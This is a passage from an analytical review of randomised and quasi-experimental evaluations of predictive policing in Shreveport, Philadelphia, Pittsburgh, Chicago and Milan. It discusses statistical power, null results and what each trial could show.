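RAND estimates that the forecast districts spent $192,742 on special operations, about 9 percent less than the $211,253 the control districts spent. Under other assumptions, the saving was 6 to 10 percent. But the forecast districts spent less because they used fewer officer hours, 5,233 against 5,999, and they had trouble finding officers. They spent slightly more per officer hour, about $37 against $35, because making the maps took analysts' time. The analysts did much of this work by hand, and RAND judged that they could not have kept it up for more than about six months.

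### Philadelphia: three ways to use a forecast

Shreveport's plan left open what officers should do once they reached a predicted square, which was the main question in Philadelphia. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared three police responses and treated the software's accuracy as secondary. Ratcliffe, who led the trial, told the National Academies workshop that the police response is even more essential to predictive policing than the analytics.

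The software was HunchLab, made by a local company, Azavea. It divided the city into 500-foot squares and combined crime records with census data, the locations of places such as schools and bus stops, and the time of day and year. It used gradient boosting, which builds several hundred decision trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Nobody can now check which inputs mattered most, because the log files were no longer available after Azavea sold the product.

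The researchers left out the airport and the district with the least crime, and randomly assigned the other 20 districts to four conditions, with five districts in each:

- In control districts, officers policed as usual and had no access to the software.
- In awareness districts, officers heard about the prediction boxes at roll-call and paid attention to them when they had time.
- In marked-car districts, officers also heard about the boxes at roll-call, and one or two uniformed officers in a marked car had the job of patrolling them.
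- Unmarked-car districts had the same arrangement, except that the officers used an unmarked car and often wore plain clothes.

The property-crime phase ran for about three months in the summer of 2015, from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. each day, and covered burglary, vehicle theft and theft from vehicles. The researchers then reassigned the districts at random for a violent-crime phase from November 2015 to January 2016. This phase ran from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. and covered homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

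HunchLab marked three boxes per district for each shift. This limited the accuracy of its forecasts, because it had to mark three boxes even in quiet districts and could mark only three in busy ones. The software also varied its top choices slightly at random so that officers would not get the same boxes day after day. Officers in another city had told HunchLab's developers that returning to the same place became boring. The researchers accepted slightly worse forecasts in the hope that officers would keep following them.

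### Why the researchers enlarged the boxes

Each box was little more than a city block and many of Philadelphia's streets are one-way, so officers had to leave a box to drive around the block and return to it. They also often drove between boxes that were close together. The researchers had planned to count crimes only inside the boxes, but after riding with officers they added every square that touched a box. Three boxes and their neighbours can cover up to 27 squares, and the average target area had roughly 20.

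The larger area includes more of the streets that officers patrolled, but it makes the forecast less selective. In the control districts, the target areas covered about 7 percent of the land and had 14 percent of the property crimes during the shift (68 of 489), so crime there was only about twice as dense as in the district as a whole.

To measure how much patrol the target areas received, observers rode in the dedicated cars on 101 shifts, 79 in the property phase and 22 in the violent phase, and recorded the car's main activity every 15 minutes. The cars had no location tracking, so the observers' records are the best available measure. At least half of the observed cars were in their target areas during only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift in the property phase, and three and three-quarter hours in the violent phase. Sometimes an arrest took the crew away for the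 rest of the shift, or a car broke down and the district had no replacement.

Nobody rode along with ordinary patrols in the awareness districts, so the trial's results don't show whether officers there ignored the boxes or visited them to no effect.

### What happened to crime in Philadelphia

The table compares the number of crimes in the target areas under each condition with the number in the control districts' target areas. A ratio below 1 means less crime.

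| Condition | Property crime (95% interval) | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 1.11 (0.43 to 2.75) | 1.56 |
| Marked car | 0.69 (0.27 to 1.78) | 1.24 |
| Unmarked car | 1.13 (0.43 to 2.84) | 1.04 |

The marked cars' ratio of 0.69 means a 31 percent reduction in property crime, with an interval from a 73 percent reduction to a 78 percent increase. The control districts' target areas had only 68 property crimes in the three-month phase, so a 31 percent reduction would mean about 20 fewer crimes across five districts. The paper describes its p-value of 0.208 as two-tailed, but it looks one-tailed, because the published estimate and its uncertainty imply a two-tailed value of about 0.4.

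Property crime in the marked-car areas was also lower in the eight hours after each shift, by 40 to 46 percent depending on the statistical model. This difference could also be due to chance, but there is no sign in it that offenders waited for the car to leave. They might still have gone to streets outside the target areas. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a study that asked more than 130 offenders to imagine seeing two police cars pass in a short time. In that study, 63 percent said they would commit the crime at another time or place, and 23 percent said they would give up for the day.

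The unmarked cars made no detectable difference to property crime. Some officers suspected that residents had learned to recognise them, since police use only a few models and these cars kept circling the same streets. If so, the unmarked cars were partly working as marked ones, and the trial did not isolate the effect of covert patrol.

The violent-crime results are even less certain. The control districts' target areas had 24 violent crimes in the whole phase, so a few incidents could change the ratios a lot. The odds of at least one violent crime in a week in the awareness districts could have been anywhere from about half to more than five times the odds in the control districts. Ratcliffe and colleagues found no theoretical reason why the patrols would have increased violence.

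*Philadelphia (Pa.) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*, an entry in CrimeSolutions, a US government database of programme ratings, rates the programme "Ineffective" and describes the increases in the awareness and marked-car districts as statistically significant. The paper reports neither increase as significant. The entry also reports a significant 46 percent reduction in property crime from marked cars, but this figure matches the paper's estimate for the eight hours after the shift, which was not significant.

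### How Philadelphia's officers reacted

The observers also talked with officers and supervisors and took notes. Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher used these notes in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer’s craft* to study how the forecasts fitted with what officers had learned on the job. Officers complained that the boxes were in the wrong place or covered the wrong time, and that the software was slow to respond to events. Some worried that it would displace their own expertise. Others found that working with the forecasts deepened their knowledge of the area.

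In the authors' example, an algorithm might treat two street corners as alike because both are near bus stops and all-night takeaways. An officer who works there knows who waits for which bus and when, and may see the corners as quite different.

Local knowledge does not necessarily make officers better forecasters. In Los Angeles and Kent, the algorithm had a higher hit rate than analysts who also used local knowledge, though those tests did not include patrol officers. Researchers in Philadelphia did not ask officers to choose their own boxes, so the trial cannot show whether the officers' complaints about accuracy were right.

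The crews of the dedicated cars did not take ordinary calls, so other officers on the shift had to handle more of them. Some crews also worried that they were not doing their share, or that they would be too far away when another officer needed help. They worried even though the rules let them leave the boxes to go to a colleague who asked for backup. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that departments involve staff from all areas in planning before introducing such a tool, even for a trial.

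### Pittsburgh: chronic and temporary hot spots

The Pittsburgh experiment found a clearer effect on crime. In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) studied chronic and temporary hot spots. Chronic hot spots have a lot of crime over long periods and are easy to find on an ordinary map. Temporary hot spots flare up briefly, and the researchers built models to predict them. Each week for 12 months, the Pittsburgh police sent uniformed officers to predicted hot spots of both kinds, which made up 0.5 percent of the city's area.

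The researchers in Pittsburgh used a crossover design, in which the same areas take turns with and without the treatment. The Los Angeles trial did something similar by switching between maps daily. But in Pittsburgh the control hot spots were also predicted hot spots, and they differed only in not getting the programme's patrols.

The control hot spots had 95 serious violent crimes and the treated ones had 71, a reduction of 25 percent. The number of victims who were African American or from other non-white groups fell by about 40 percent. Fitzpatrick and colleagues report that the overall reduction was statistically significant.

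The size of the patrols' effect is still uncertain because the crime totals are small. If the two groups of hot spots would have had equal numbers of crimes without the patrols, a rough calculation from the totals alone puts the effect between a 45 percent reduction and a 2 percent increase. The true effect could easily be close to the 14 percent average reduction in Braga and Weisburd's hot-spot tests.

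The researchers found no evidence that the patrols displaced crime, and weak evidence that crime also fell in adjacent areas. They also found no evidence that the patrols led to excessive arrests of minority residents or anyone else. The patrols were community-oriented, so the finding about arrests may not apply to a programme like the one in Shreveport's Districts A and B, where officers deliberately stopped people for minor offences.

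Foot patrols had a statistically significant effect, and car patrols did not. As with the two slopes in Los Angeles, this does not establish that foot patrols work better than car patrols, but it is a reason not to assume that a result from officers on foot will hold for officers in cars.

Patrols reduced violent crime by a larger percentage in temporary hot spots than in chronic ones, but they prevented more crimes in the chronic ones. Police can find chronic hot spots without a sophisticated model, so the forecasts were most useful in the places where patrols prevented fewer crimes. The temporary hot spots did help with another of the researchers' goals, which was to spread patrols more evenly across the city.

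Some of the people who evaluated the forecasts had also built them, as in Los Angeles. This is a minor concern for the main result in Pittsburgh, because the experiment tested the effect of extra patrol, not whether the researchers' models beat an analyst's map.

### What each trial compared

These trials made different comparisons, so their results do not simply conflict. In Los Angeles and Shreveport, both groups had places to patrol, and the trials tested whether a forecast chose those places better than the existing method did. The Philadelphia and Pittsburgh trials tested whether patrolling the predicted places reduced crime there compared with leaving them to normal policing.

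| Trial | Police action with forecasts | Comparison | Where researchers counted crime | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Patrol of the algorithm's boxes in spare time | Patrol of an analyst's boxes in spare time | Whole division | About 1% less crime, within chance |
| Shreveport | Overtime operations in forecast squares | Overtime operations at clusters of recent crime | Whole district | 16 fewer property crimes per district, within chance |
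| Philadelphia | Roll-call briefing, alone or with a dedicated marked or unmarked car | Normal policing, with no access to the forecasts | Boxes and the squares touching them | 31% less property crime with marked cars, within chance; no clear effect otherwise |
| Pittsburgh | Extra foot or car patrol at predicted hot spots | Predicted hot spots without the extra patrol | Hot spots, with a check on adjacent areas | 25% less serious violent crime, reported as significant |

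## What does a null result from such a trial mean?

A null result means that chance could plausibly explain the difference between the groups, so the tool may still have had an effect. The Shreveport and Philadelphia trials were so small that they would probably have missed a 14 percent reduction in crime, the average in Braga and Weisburd's hot-spot tests. The null results from these two trials are therefore weak evidence against forecasting. The Los Angeles result is more informative because that trial could rule out a large advantage for the algorithm's map over the analysts'.

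### Four explanations, applied to Shreveport

A trial of a forecasting tool can produce a null result because the idea behind the tool is wrong, because the police did not carry out the plan (implementation failure), because the comparison group got nearly the same treatment, or because the trial was too small to detect a real effect. Several of these can be true at once. The right response depends on the cause. A force should drop a tool that rests on a wrong idea, but if nobody followed the plan, the trial did not really test it.

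RAND considered all four for Shreveport. The program there was based on the idea that vandalism and other signs of disorder come before more serious crime, so police can prevent burglaries and thefts by dealing with disorder early. The trial hardly tested this idea, because nobody specified what officers should do about disorder in the marked squares.

The evidence for implementation failure is strong. RAND concluded that neither command ran the programme the department had proposed, which depended on monthly planning meetings that never took place. The department also extended the trial by a month because it had grant money left over. This added December, when officers worked the fewest hours on the programme.

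A null result from a programme that was poorly implemented means different things to a police chief and a researcher. Shreveport had a federal grant and its own analysts but still could not keep the programme going for seven months, which should worry a police chief thinking of adopting it. The trial gives a researcher little evidence either way about whether forecasts can reduce crime when officers act on them.

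The control districts also ran their own overtime operations, possibly in much the same places. RAND adds that they may have learned about the forecasts at department-wide meetings on crime statistics, though it thinks this exposure was limited. Nobody measured how far the two kinds of map overlapped, so it is unclear how much of the null result the overlap explains. If both maps sent officers to the same places, the null result was correct, because switching maps would have made no difference.

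Finally, the trial was too small. RAND puts the statistical power of its tests at between 0.1 and 0.3, when researchers usually want at least 0.8. For the power to reach 0.8, property crime in the forecast districts would have had to fall by about 16 crimes per district per month, or roughly 30 percent, but it fell by 5.7. Crime in the control districts also fell, by 3.4, so the difference between the two declines would have had to be about 13 crimes a month, a quarter of the usual total.

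Even that is optimistic, because RAND's power table treats 42 observations, one for each district in each month, as independent. But the department randomised only six districts, and the months within a district share the same commander and many of the same local crime problems. The table's lowest power figure, 0.08, is not much use because it is the probability of detecting an effect as large as the difference the trial observed, which is low for any clearly non-significant result. A more useful figure is the power to detect an effect that someone had reason to expect beforehand.

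RAND mostly says that it found no statistical evidence of a reduction. But at one point in its report it says the non-significant difference means the programme "did not reduce property crime", and in its cost analysis it concludes that the programme cost less without affecting crime. A trial this small cannot show that crime was unaffected. NCJRS (2014), a US government library of justice research, makes a different error in its abstract of the report, attributing the result to the "low statistical power of the predictive model". The trial lacked power, and a better model would not have fixed that unless it had produced a much larger effect.

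### What the Philadelphia trial could detect

Ratcliffe and colleagues published enough numbers to estimate roughly the smallest effect their trial could reliably detect, though their paper doesn't include this calculation. The calculation starts from the 68 property crimes in the control districts' target areas and the about 47 that would remain after a 31 percent reduction, the estimated effect of marked cars.

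Two sources of variation make this comparison uncertain. Crime counts go up and down by chance, and some districts have much more crime than others whatever the police do. The standard error of the logarithm of the crime ratio combines the two:

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{T}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.46}{5} + \frac{1}{68} + \frac{1}{47}} \approx 0.47$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance between districts, $k$ is the number of districts in each group, and $C$ and $T$ are the numbers of crimes in the control and treated groups. A variance of 0.46 means that a district one standard deviation above average has about twice the crime of an average one. The paper's own standard deviation for the marked-car estimate is 0.470, so the rough formula works well here.

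The minimum detectable effect follows from the standard error. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the true ratio of crime in treated areas to crime in control areas has to be as low as

$$e^{-2.8 \times SE} = e^{-2.8 \times 0.47} \approx 0.27$$

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the number of standard errors needed for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin that makes significance 80 percent likely. A ratio of 0.27 means that the marked cars would have had to prevent 73 percent of property crimes for the trial to have that 80 percent chance. The variance between districts is uncertain, and the range the paper gives for it would put the minimum detectable effect between 59 and 85 percent.

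If marked cars reduced crime by 14 percent, the trial had about a 6 percent chance of a significant result, compared with 5 percent if the cars had no effect. Low power would also have made a positive result misleading, because only an observed reduction of at least 60 percent would have been significant. If the true effect was modest, any significant reduction would have greatly overestimated it.

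Running the trial for longer would hardly have helped, as the same formula shows:

| Districts per group | Length | Standard error | Minimum detectable reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (as run) | 90 days | 0.47 | 73% |
| 5 | 180 days | 0.45 | 72% |
| 5 | Unlimited | 0.43 | 70% |
| 10 | 90 days | 0.33 | 60% |
| 23 | 90 days | 0.22 | 46% |

Extra days reduce only the chance variation in the counts, about a sixth of the total variance. The rest comes from differences between districts, which would remain in a longer trial with the same ten districts. Adding districts reduces both, but detecting a 31 percent reduction would take more than 60 districts in each group, and Philadelphia has only 21 outside the airport. Each district could instead alternate between periods with and without the patrols, as hot spots did in Pittsburgh. If that completely removed the differences between districts, a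 trial in the original ten could detect a reduction of about 41 percent.

### Rare crimes in small areas

Ratcliffe and colleagues attribute the lack of significant results mainly to floor effects, meaning that crime was already so low that patrols had little to prevent. In the control districts, about 40 percent of daytime shifts passed without a targeted property crime anywhere in the district, and about 70 percent of evening shifts passed without a violent one. For property crime, though, the calculation above suggests that differences between districts were a bigger problem than low counts.

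Other researchers had already encountered low base rates in smaller cities. Hinkle and colleagues (2013) re-examined a hot-spot trial covering more than 100 street blocks in three cities. *Was the pope to blame?* (Taylor and Ratcliffe, 2020) reports that this trial had less than a 10 percent chance of detecting an average drop of one call to the police per block, and less than a 25 percent chance for a drop of two. Hinkle and colleagues suggested including more places.

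Taylor and Ratcliffe tested that suggestion and three others in thought experiments based on the Philadelphia data. Their title refers to Pope Francis's visit to the city in September 2015, which kept the police too busy to extend the property-crime phase. They looked only at the original prediction boxes, not the surrounding squares. At least one property crime occurred in the boxes on 3.3 percent of days in the control districts and 1.3 percent in the marked-car districts. That is a 60 percent reduction, but the counts are only about 15 days and 6 days, out of 450 in each group.

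They then asked how likely various designs would be to detect a 60 percent reduction. They calculated the power of each design with a standard formula and again by simulation:

| Design | Power, formula | Power, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| As run | 14% | 25% |
| Twice as many days | 14% | 24% |
| 15 marked-car districts and 5 control districts | 24% | 36% |
| 23 districts per group, as if the city were as big as London | 32% | 63% |
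| Patrol areas 5 times as large | 36% | Over 99% |
| Patrol areas 15 times as large | 85% | Over 99% |

Doubling the length of the trial would have made almost no difference to its statistical power, so the pope's visit was not the reason that power was low. Adding districts raised power, but even 46 districts were not enough to reach 80 percent. Enlarging the patrol areas was the only single change that raised power above that level. These figures are optimistic because they use one-sided tests and assume that the true effect was as large as the one observed.

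The case for larger areas also depends on crime rising in proportion to area, even though the software had already picked the squares with the highest predicted crime, and on one car being just as effective over fifteen times as much ground. Taylor and Ratcliffe acknowledge that both assumptions are questionable. They calculate that a trial with areas five times as large could still detect a 35 percent reduction, which leaves some room for a weaker effect.

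That calculation comes from the simulation, which is probably too optimistic about large areas. To imitate large areas, Taylor and Ratcliffe relabelled randomly chosen days without a crime as days with one. This spreads the extra crime evenly across districts, but real districts differ a lot. This even spread may be why the simulation gives over 99 percent for areas five times as large, while the formula gives only 36 percent.

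Enlarging the areas would also change what the trial tested. Vendors market forecasting software as precise, and a forecast covering fifteen times as much ground would be much closer to an ordinary hot-spot map. Taylor and Ratcliffe are concerned instead that larger areas would put more residents under extra police attention.

### Two opposite verdicts on one trial

The trial justifies neither CrimeSolutions' rating of the Philadelphia programme as "Ineffective" nor Taylor and Ratcliffe's description of the marked-car patrols as "a demonstrably effective treatment".

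According to CrimeSolutions, its rating implies that a programme is "unlikely to result in the intended outcome(s)". But the trial's interval for marked cars includes both a large reduction and a large increase in property crime, so it cannot support that prediction, and "inconclusive" would be a more accurate rating.

The entry's account of the results is also unreliable. It calls differences significant that the paper does not, and it contradicts itself, reporting first that awareness patrols did not differ significantly from normal policing in property or violent crime, and then that they had a significant increase in violent crime. The entry also treats the three patrol strategies as three studies, although all three come from the same article and were compared with the same five control districts. If those districts happened to have unusually little violent crime that winter, all three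 strategies would look worse on violent crime than they were.

CrimeSolutions rates hot-spot policing in general "Effective" for reducing overall crime. The Philadelphia trial would probably have produced a null result even if its patrols had worked as well as hot-spot patrols usually do, so the difference between the two ratings is not good evidence that adding forecasts made hot-spot policing less effective.

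The researchers' more favourable reading has problems too. In a web summary, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* (2025), Ratcliffe estimates that a marked car in each of the city's 21 districts would prevent 256 serious property crimes a year. Scaling up the trial's interval in the same way gives a range from about 600 fewer crimes to about 650 more. Ratcliffe warns against stating categorically that the cars reduced crime, but also says they appear to have been effective.

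Taylor and Ratcliffe also plotted weekly property crime for whole districts, and it fell below its expected range during the trial only in the marked-car districts. This is weak evidence that the marked cars reduced crime, because the dip began before the patrols did. Taylor and Ratcliffe think their smoothing method partly explains the early dip, and they call the graph exploratory. The marked cars' property-crime result was also the best of six, since the trial tested three strategies on two types of crime, and the best of several noisy results will often look good by luck. But the researchers had predicted that visible patrols would deter crime, and the wider evidence on hot-spot policing makes some reduction plausible.

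### Better ways to report a null result

An interval is more useful than a label of "significant" or "not significant" because it gives the range of effects that fit the data. This is especially true for Philadelphia, where the p-values that the paper calls two-tailed look one-tailed, because the interval is the same either way. Ratcliffe and Taylor (2025) have deposited the trial's data in a research archive under the title *Policing Predicted Crime Areas*, which may let others check the p-values.

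Researchers who want to show that a tool makes no important difference can use an equivalence test. Before the trial, they choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter in practice. They then test whether the data rule out both a benefit and a harm larger than the margin. With the usual 5 percent threshold, this is the same as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the effect lies within the margin on either side of zero.

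The table applies this to three of the trials. The 10 percent margin is only an illustration, since none of the trials had a margin set in advance, and the intervals are rough calculations from the published figures. The Shreveport interval is probably too narrow because it doesn't include the extra uncertainty from having only six districts.

| Comparison | Estimated change in crime | 90% interval | Within 10% either way? |
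|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles: algorithm's map against analyst's | −1% | −6% to +4% | Yes |
| Shreveport: forecasts against ordinary maps | −4% | −29% to +20% | No |
| Philadelphia: marked cars against normal policing | −31% | −68% to +50% | No |

The Shreveport and Philadelphia trials were inconclusive because they neither showed a difference nor ruled out an important one. In Los Angeles, the choice of map probably changed total crime by less than 10 percent. If a change of 5 percent is large enough to matter, that trial would also be inconclusive.

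The right margin depends on the decision. If software costs little and needs no extra officers, a 2 percent reduction in crime might justify buying it, and none of these trials could rule out a reduction of that size. A programme that takes two officers off other work for every shift would need to reduce crime by more.

### Who should have to prove what?

An inconclusive trial should not count in a tool's favour. Supporters can fairly say that the Shreveport trial did not show that forecasts fail, but it did not show that they work either. If every small trial with a null result counted as "not yet disproved", a vendor could keep a useless product on the market by never running a large trial.

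This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the tool. A new system takes money and analysts' time, and it may direct police attention at people who have done nothing wrong. RAND comes close to this position in saying it is unclear that a predictive map is necessary when a traditional one is available. A force can reasonably decline to buy software on those grounds without believing it is useless.

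However, the burden-of-proof argument only addresses what to do while the evidence is poor. It does not turn a weak null result into evidence of no effect. It also favours whatever a force already does, which may never have had a proper test. If an analyst's map costs as much as the software and nobody has evaluated either, there is less reason to demand proof only for the software.

What a null result means also depends on evidence from outside the trial. Dozens of studies support extra patrol at crime hot spots, so the inconclusive Philadelphia result should barely change anyone's view of marked cars. The claim that forecasts reduce crime more than an ordinary hot-spot map has much less support, mainly better hit rates in a few silent tests. Shreveport's null result does little to weaken that claim, but a police force that acted on the claim would still be relying mostly on hit rates.

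## What did evaluations without random assignment find?

In Milan, a police force with forecasting software solved more serial robberies than a force without it, and there is fairly good evidence that the software and the officers who ran it caused the difference. Evaluations in Chicago, the German state of Baden-Württemberg and the Netherlands found no clear sign that forecasts prevented crime. All four evaluations were quasi-experiments, so each relied on an assumption in place of random assignment. That assumption was most believable in Milan and least believable in the Netherlands.

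### Chicago: a list of 426 people

In 2013 the Chicago police piloted the first version of the Strategic Subjects List, which they had developed with the Illinois Institute of Technology. The model estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim, but not their risk of shooting somebody else. It used only two counts of the person's links to homicide victims over the past five years, with recent links given more weight. The first was the number of direct links, in which police had arrested the person together with someone who later became a homicide victim. The second was the number of indirect links, in which the person and the victim had each been arrested with the same third person.

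The plan was to give each of the city's 22 police districts the names of its 20 highest-scoring people, plus everyone whose score reached the maximum. But a central police unit reviewed the list and made some changes based on its own intelligence, so the final 426 people were not simply those with the highest scores.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for RAND in *Predictions put into practice*. Headquarters had told district commanders to use the city's existing gang-violence programmes where possible, but otherwise left them to decide what to do. In 7 districts, commanders sent officers to contact the people on the list, usually at home. In 10, officers were to approach people on the list if they happened to notice them, and the other 5 did some of both. The researchers also watched 48 presentations at meetings where commanders were supposed to account for their results,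 and nobody mentioned the list in 33 of them. The researchers came to doubt "whether this should be considered a prevention strategy".

### Finding a comparison group in Chicago

The police were not willing to choose people for the list at random, so the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 other people with at least one link to a homicide victim. They used propensity scores, which are estimates of how likely each person was to end up on the list given their age, sex, race, arrests, police contacts and links to victims. Each person in the comparison group got a weight

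$$w_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{1 - p(x_i)}$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the propensity score of a person with characteristics $x_i$. Someone with an even chance of being on the list gets a weight of 1, and someone with a 10 percent chance gets a weight of 0.11. The comparison therefore depends mostly on people who looked very much like those on the list. After weighting, the 17,754 people carried about as much statistical information as 273. The model's average risk score was still higher on the list (269 against 209), so the researchers adjusted for that as well.

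The table shows the results for the following year. A ratio above 1 means higher odds for people on the list. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a homicide | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.9 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.2 to 6.7 |
| Arrest for a homicide | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.9 |

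Saunders and colleagues found no evidence that the list protected anyone, but the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm. The only significant difference was in arrests for shootings, and the counts were very small. Police arrested 9 people on the list for a shooting, against 5 in the matched group. The researchers tested five outcomes, and a strict correction for testing that many would leave this difference just short of significance.

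The police said the extra arrests came from officers looking through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. If so, the list may have helped to solve shootings without preventing any. A more worrying possibility is that the extra police attention provoked shootings. The researchers tried to check whether the shootings happened before or after the list came out, but the records had a date for only five of the nine. They think the attention is unlikely to have provoked shootings, partly because nobody they interviewed mentioned a surge in shootings by people on the list.

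They also ran a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that does not. People on the list had about 50 percent higher odds of a recorded contact with an officer, so the researchers tested whether contact led to the arrests. Contact accounted for hardly any of the link between the list and the arrests. We would expect this result if officers went straight to the list for suspects, or if the people on the list were simply more likely to shoot someone in the first place.

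Matching cannot rule out that last explanation. It works only if the researchers measured everything that affected both who got on the list and who later became involved in a shooting. Their data did not include the central unit's intelligence. If the unit added people whom officers already suspected of carrying guns, police would probably have arrested more of them for shootings than people in the matched group, even without the list.

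The district quotas may have biased the comparison in the other direction. Someone with a middling score could make the top 20 in a quiet district but not in a violent one. Unlisted people with similar scores therefore probably lived in more dangerous places than those on the list, which would make the list look more protective than it was. Saunders and colleagues do not include district among the characteristics they matched on.

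### Chicago's homicide count

The researchers also tested whether homicides fell across the whole city after the list was issued. They fitted a time-series model of the usual seasonal pattern and long-run trend, and added a term for a drop beginning in April 2013. The estimated drop was 3.9 homicides a month, which was statistically significant.

They then ran placebo tests, repeating the analysis as if the list had come out in a different month. A false start in February 2013 gave an even larger drop, of 6.3 homicides a month, and they report significant drops for false starts as early as October 2012. The analysis assumes that homicides would have continued on their earlier path without the list. The placebo tests show that homicides had already left that path months before the list came out, so the drop cannot be attributed to the list.

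Protecting the people on Chicago's list from being killed could hardly have changed the city's homicide total much. The city had 405 homicides in the year after the list came out, and only 3 of the victims were on it. Saving all three would have reduced homicides by less than 1 percent. To reduce them further, the police would have had to stop people on the list from killing others.

When the study came out in 2016, the Chicago police called its findings "no longer relevant", according to BBC News' *Gun crime tech 'failed to save lives' in Chicago*. They said that a newer model took more into account, such as recent arrests for violent offences, and that they now used the list to arrange visits to the people on it and their families. The study did cover only the first version, and the developers had reached a fourth by 2015. But the evidence that Saunders and colleagues cite for the later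 model is about accuracy. The developers reported that 29 percent of the 400 highest-ranked people became involved in gun violence within 18 months. Apparently no one published a test of whether any later version prevented shootings, and the city eventually dropped the list.

### Milan: two forces taking turns

KeyCrime, the software in Milan, deals with robberies of shops, banks and other businesses. Mario Venturi, a police officer there, developed it after noticing that many robbers struck repeatedly and kept to the same habits. A team of four officers interviews victims, collects security-camera footage and uses the software to link robberies by the same group. The software then predicts where and when that group will strike next. Patrols get a report with photographs, the group's usual method and means of transport, and a map of where it is likely to go. The forecast is for the next place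 a particular group will rob, and the police may not be able to name the group's members, so it is not quite place-based or person-based.

Mastrobuoni (2019), in *Crime is Terribly Revealing*, found that groups of repeat robbers were predictable. In 70 percent of repeat robberies, the group chose the type of business it had robbed most often before, such as a pharmacy. In 34 percent, it returned to the neighbourhood, out of 22, where it had struck most often. About 60 percent of repeat robberies came within a week of the group's previous one.

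To measure whether the predictions helped, Mastrobuoni used the way Milan divides policing between two forces. The Polizia and the Carabinieri do much the same job, but at first only the Polizia had KeyCrime. At any time the Polizia patrols two of the city's three sectors and the Carabinieri patrol the third, and the forces rotate about every six hours. The Carabinieri cover a given sector on a given shift only one day in three. If someone robs a pharmacy at five on a Tuesday afternoon, the case may go to the Carabinieri, while the same robbery a day later would go to the Polizia. Because neither force can choose the easy cases, the rotation assigns cases almost at random.

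The two forces might still differ in skill. Mastrobuoni dealt with this by looking separately at the first robbery in each series, when KeyCrime has no earlier crimes by the group to learn from. The table shows the share of robberies in 2008 and 2009 that led to an arrest before the group robbed again.

| | Polizia, with KeyCrime | Carabinieri, without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First robbery in a series | 14.8% of 420 | 13.0% of 161 | 1.7 points |
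| Later robberies | 15.0% of 513 | 5.6% of 161 | 9.4 points |

The two forces solved similar shares of first robberies, but the Polizia solved a much larger share of later ones. Subtracting the first difference from the second gives an estimated effect of KeyCrime of about 8 percentage points. This approach, called difference-in-differences, assumes that any gap in skill between the forces would be the same for first and later robberies. The estimate is imprecise, partly because the Carabinieri solved only nine of the later robberies. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, with a 95 percent interval from zero to about 16 points.

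### Checking the Milan result

The Polizia might have done better on later robberies simply because it covers two-thirds of the city and so learns more about each group. Mastrobuoni tested this using a delay in the system. The KeyCrime team waits until the next day to interview victims, so if a group strikes twice in one day, the patrols have no updated forecast for the second robbery. The Polizia solved less than 5 percent of these same-day repeats, but more than 15 percent of those that came a day later. The Carabinieri, who had no forecasts to update, showed no such increase, although their numbers are small.

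In 2010, prosecutors made the Polizia share its reports with the Carabinieri. The Carabinieri's success rate on later robberies then rose from 5.6 to 11.8 percent, and most of the gap between the forces disappeared. Explaining the results on first robberies, same-day repeats and shared reports without KeyCrime would take an unusual coincidence.

The more skilled robbers could still undermine the comparison by learning the rota and striking where the Carabinieri were on duty, which would give the Carabinieri the harder cases. Mastrobuoni looked for signs of this and found none. Shift changes also cause some disruption. In a companion paper, Mastrobuoni found that robberies during shift changes were 30 percent less likely to lead to an arrest, but leaving out robberies close to a shift change makes the KeyCrime result stronger.

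One remaining weakness is that the Polizia's own KeyCrime team collected the data. The Carabinieri patrol a third of the city but handled only 26 percent of the recorded robberies in 2008 and 2009. Mastrobuoni suggests that the Polizia may have missed some robberies in the first year. If it mostly missed cases that the Carabinieri had solved, KeyCrime would look better than it was. But the estimates are similar for later years, when the Carabinieri's share was close to a third.

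The study also cannot separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of the officers' work. Four officers spent their working days interviewing victims and studying footage, and the software of the time could not match photographs by itself. A force that bought the program without setting up such a team might get much less from it.

### From more arrests to fewer robberies

The evidence that KeyCrime reduced the number of robberies is weaker. After rising for years, bank robberies in Milan fell from about 1.4 to 0.5 per 100,000 people per month between 2008 and 2011, while several other types of crime that had been rising did not begin to fall. But Milan is only one city, and it adopted the software when robberies were unusually common, so they might have fallen anyway.

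Mastrobuoni does not rely on that trend and instead estimates the benefit from the arrests. If each robbery has a probability $c$ of leading to an arrest, and a group carries on until police catch it, the group commits on average $1/c$ robberies. Taking the effect of KeyCrime as 10 points, a rough average of the first-robbery and same-day estimates, gives

$$\frac{1}{0.056} \approx 17.8 \quad \text{without KeyCrime, and} \quad \frac{1}{0.156} \approx 6.4 \quad \text{with it.}$$

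On this basis, Mastrobuoni estimates that KeyCrime prevents about 935 robberies for each year's new groups, saving around €2.5 million in stolen money alone. The four officers cost less than €100,000 a year. The true saving could be far smaller, since the bottom of the 95 percent interval is close to zero robberies prevented. But even a small fraction of the estimated benefit would cover the tool's cost.

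### Catching robbers and placing patrols

KeyCrime is mainly meant to help police catch particular robbers, whereas most place-based tools are meant to deter crime. Mastrobuoni draws this distinction in Diplomatic Courier's *Do algorithms help to reduce crime*, and points out that arrests avoid the problem of displacement.

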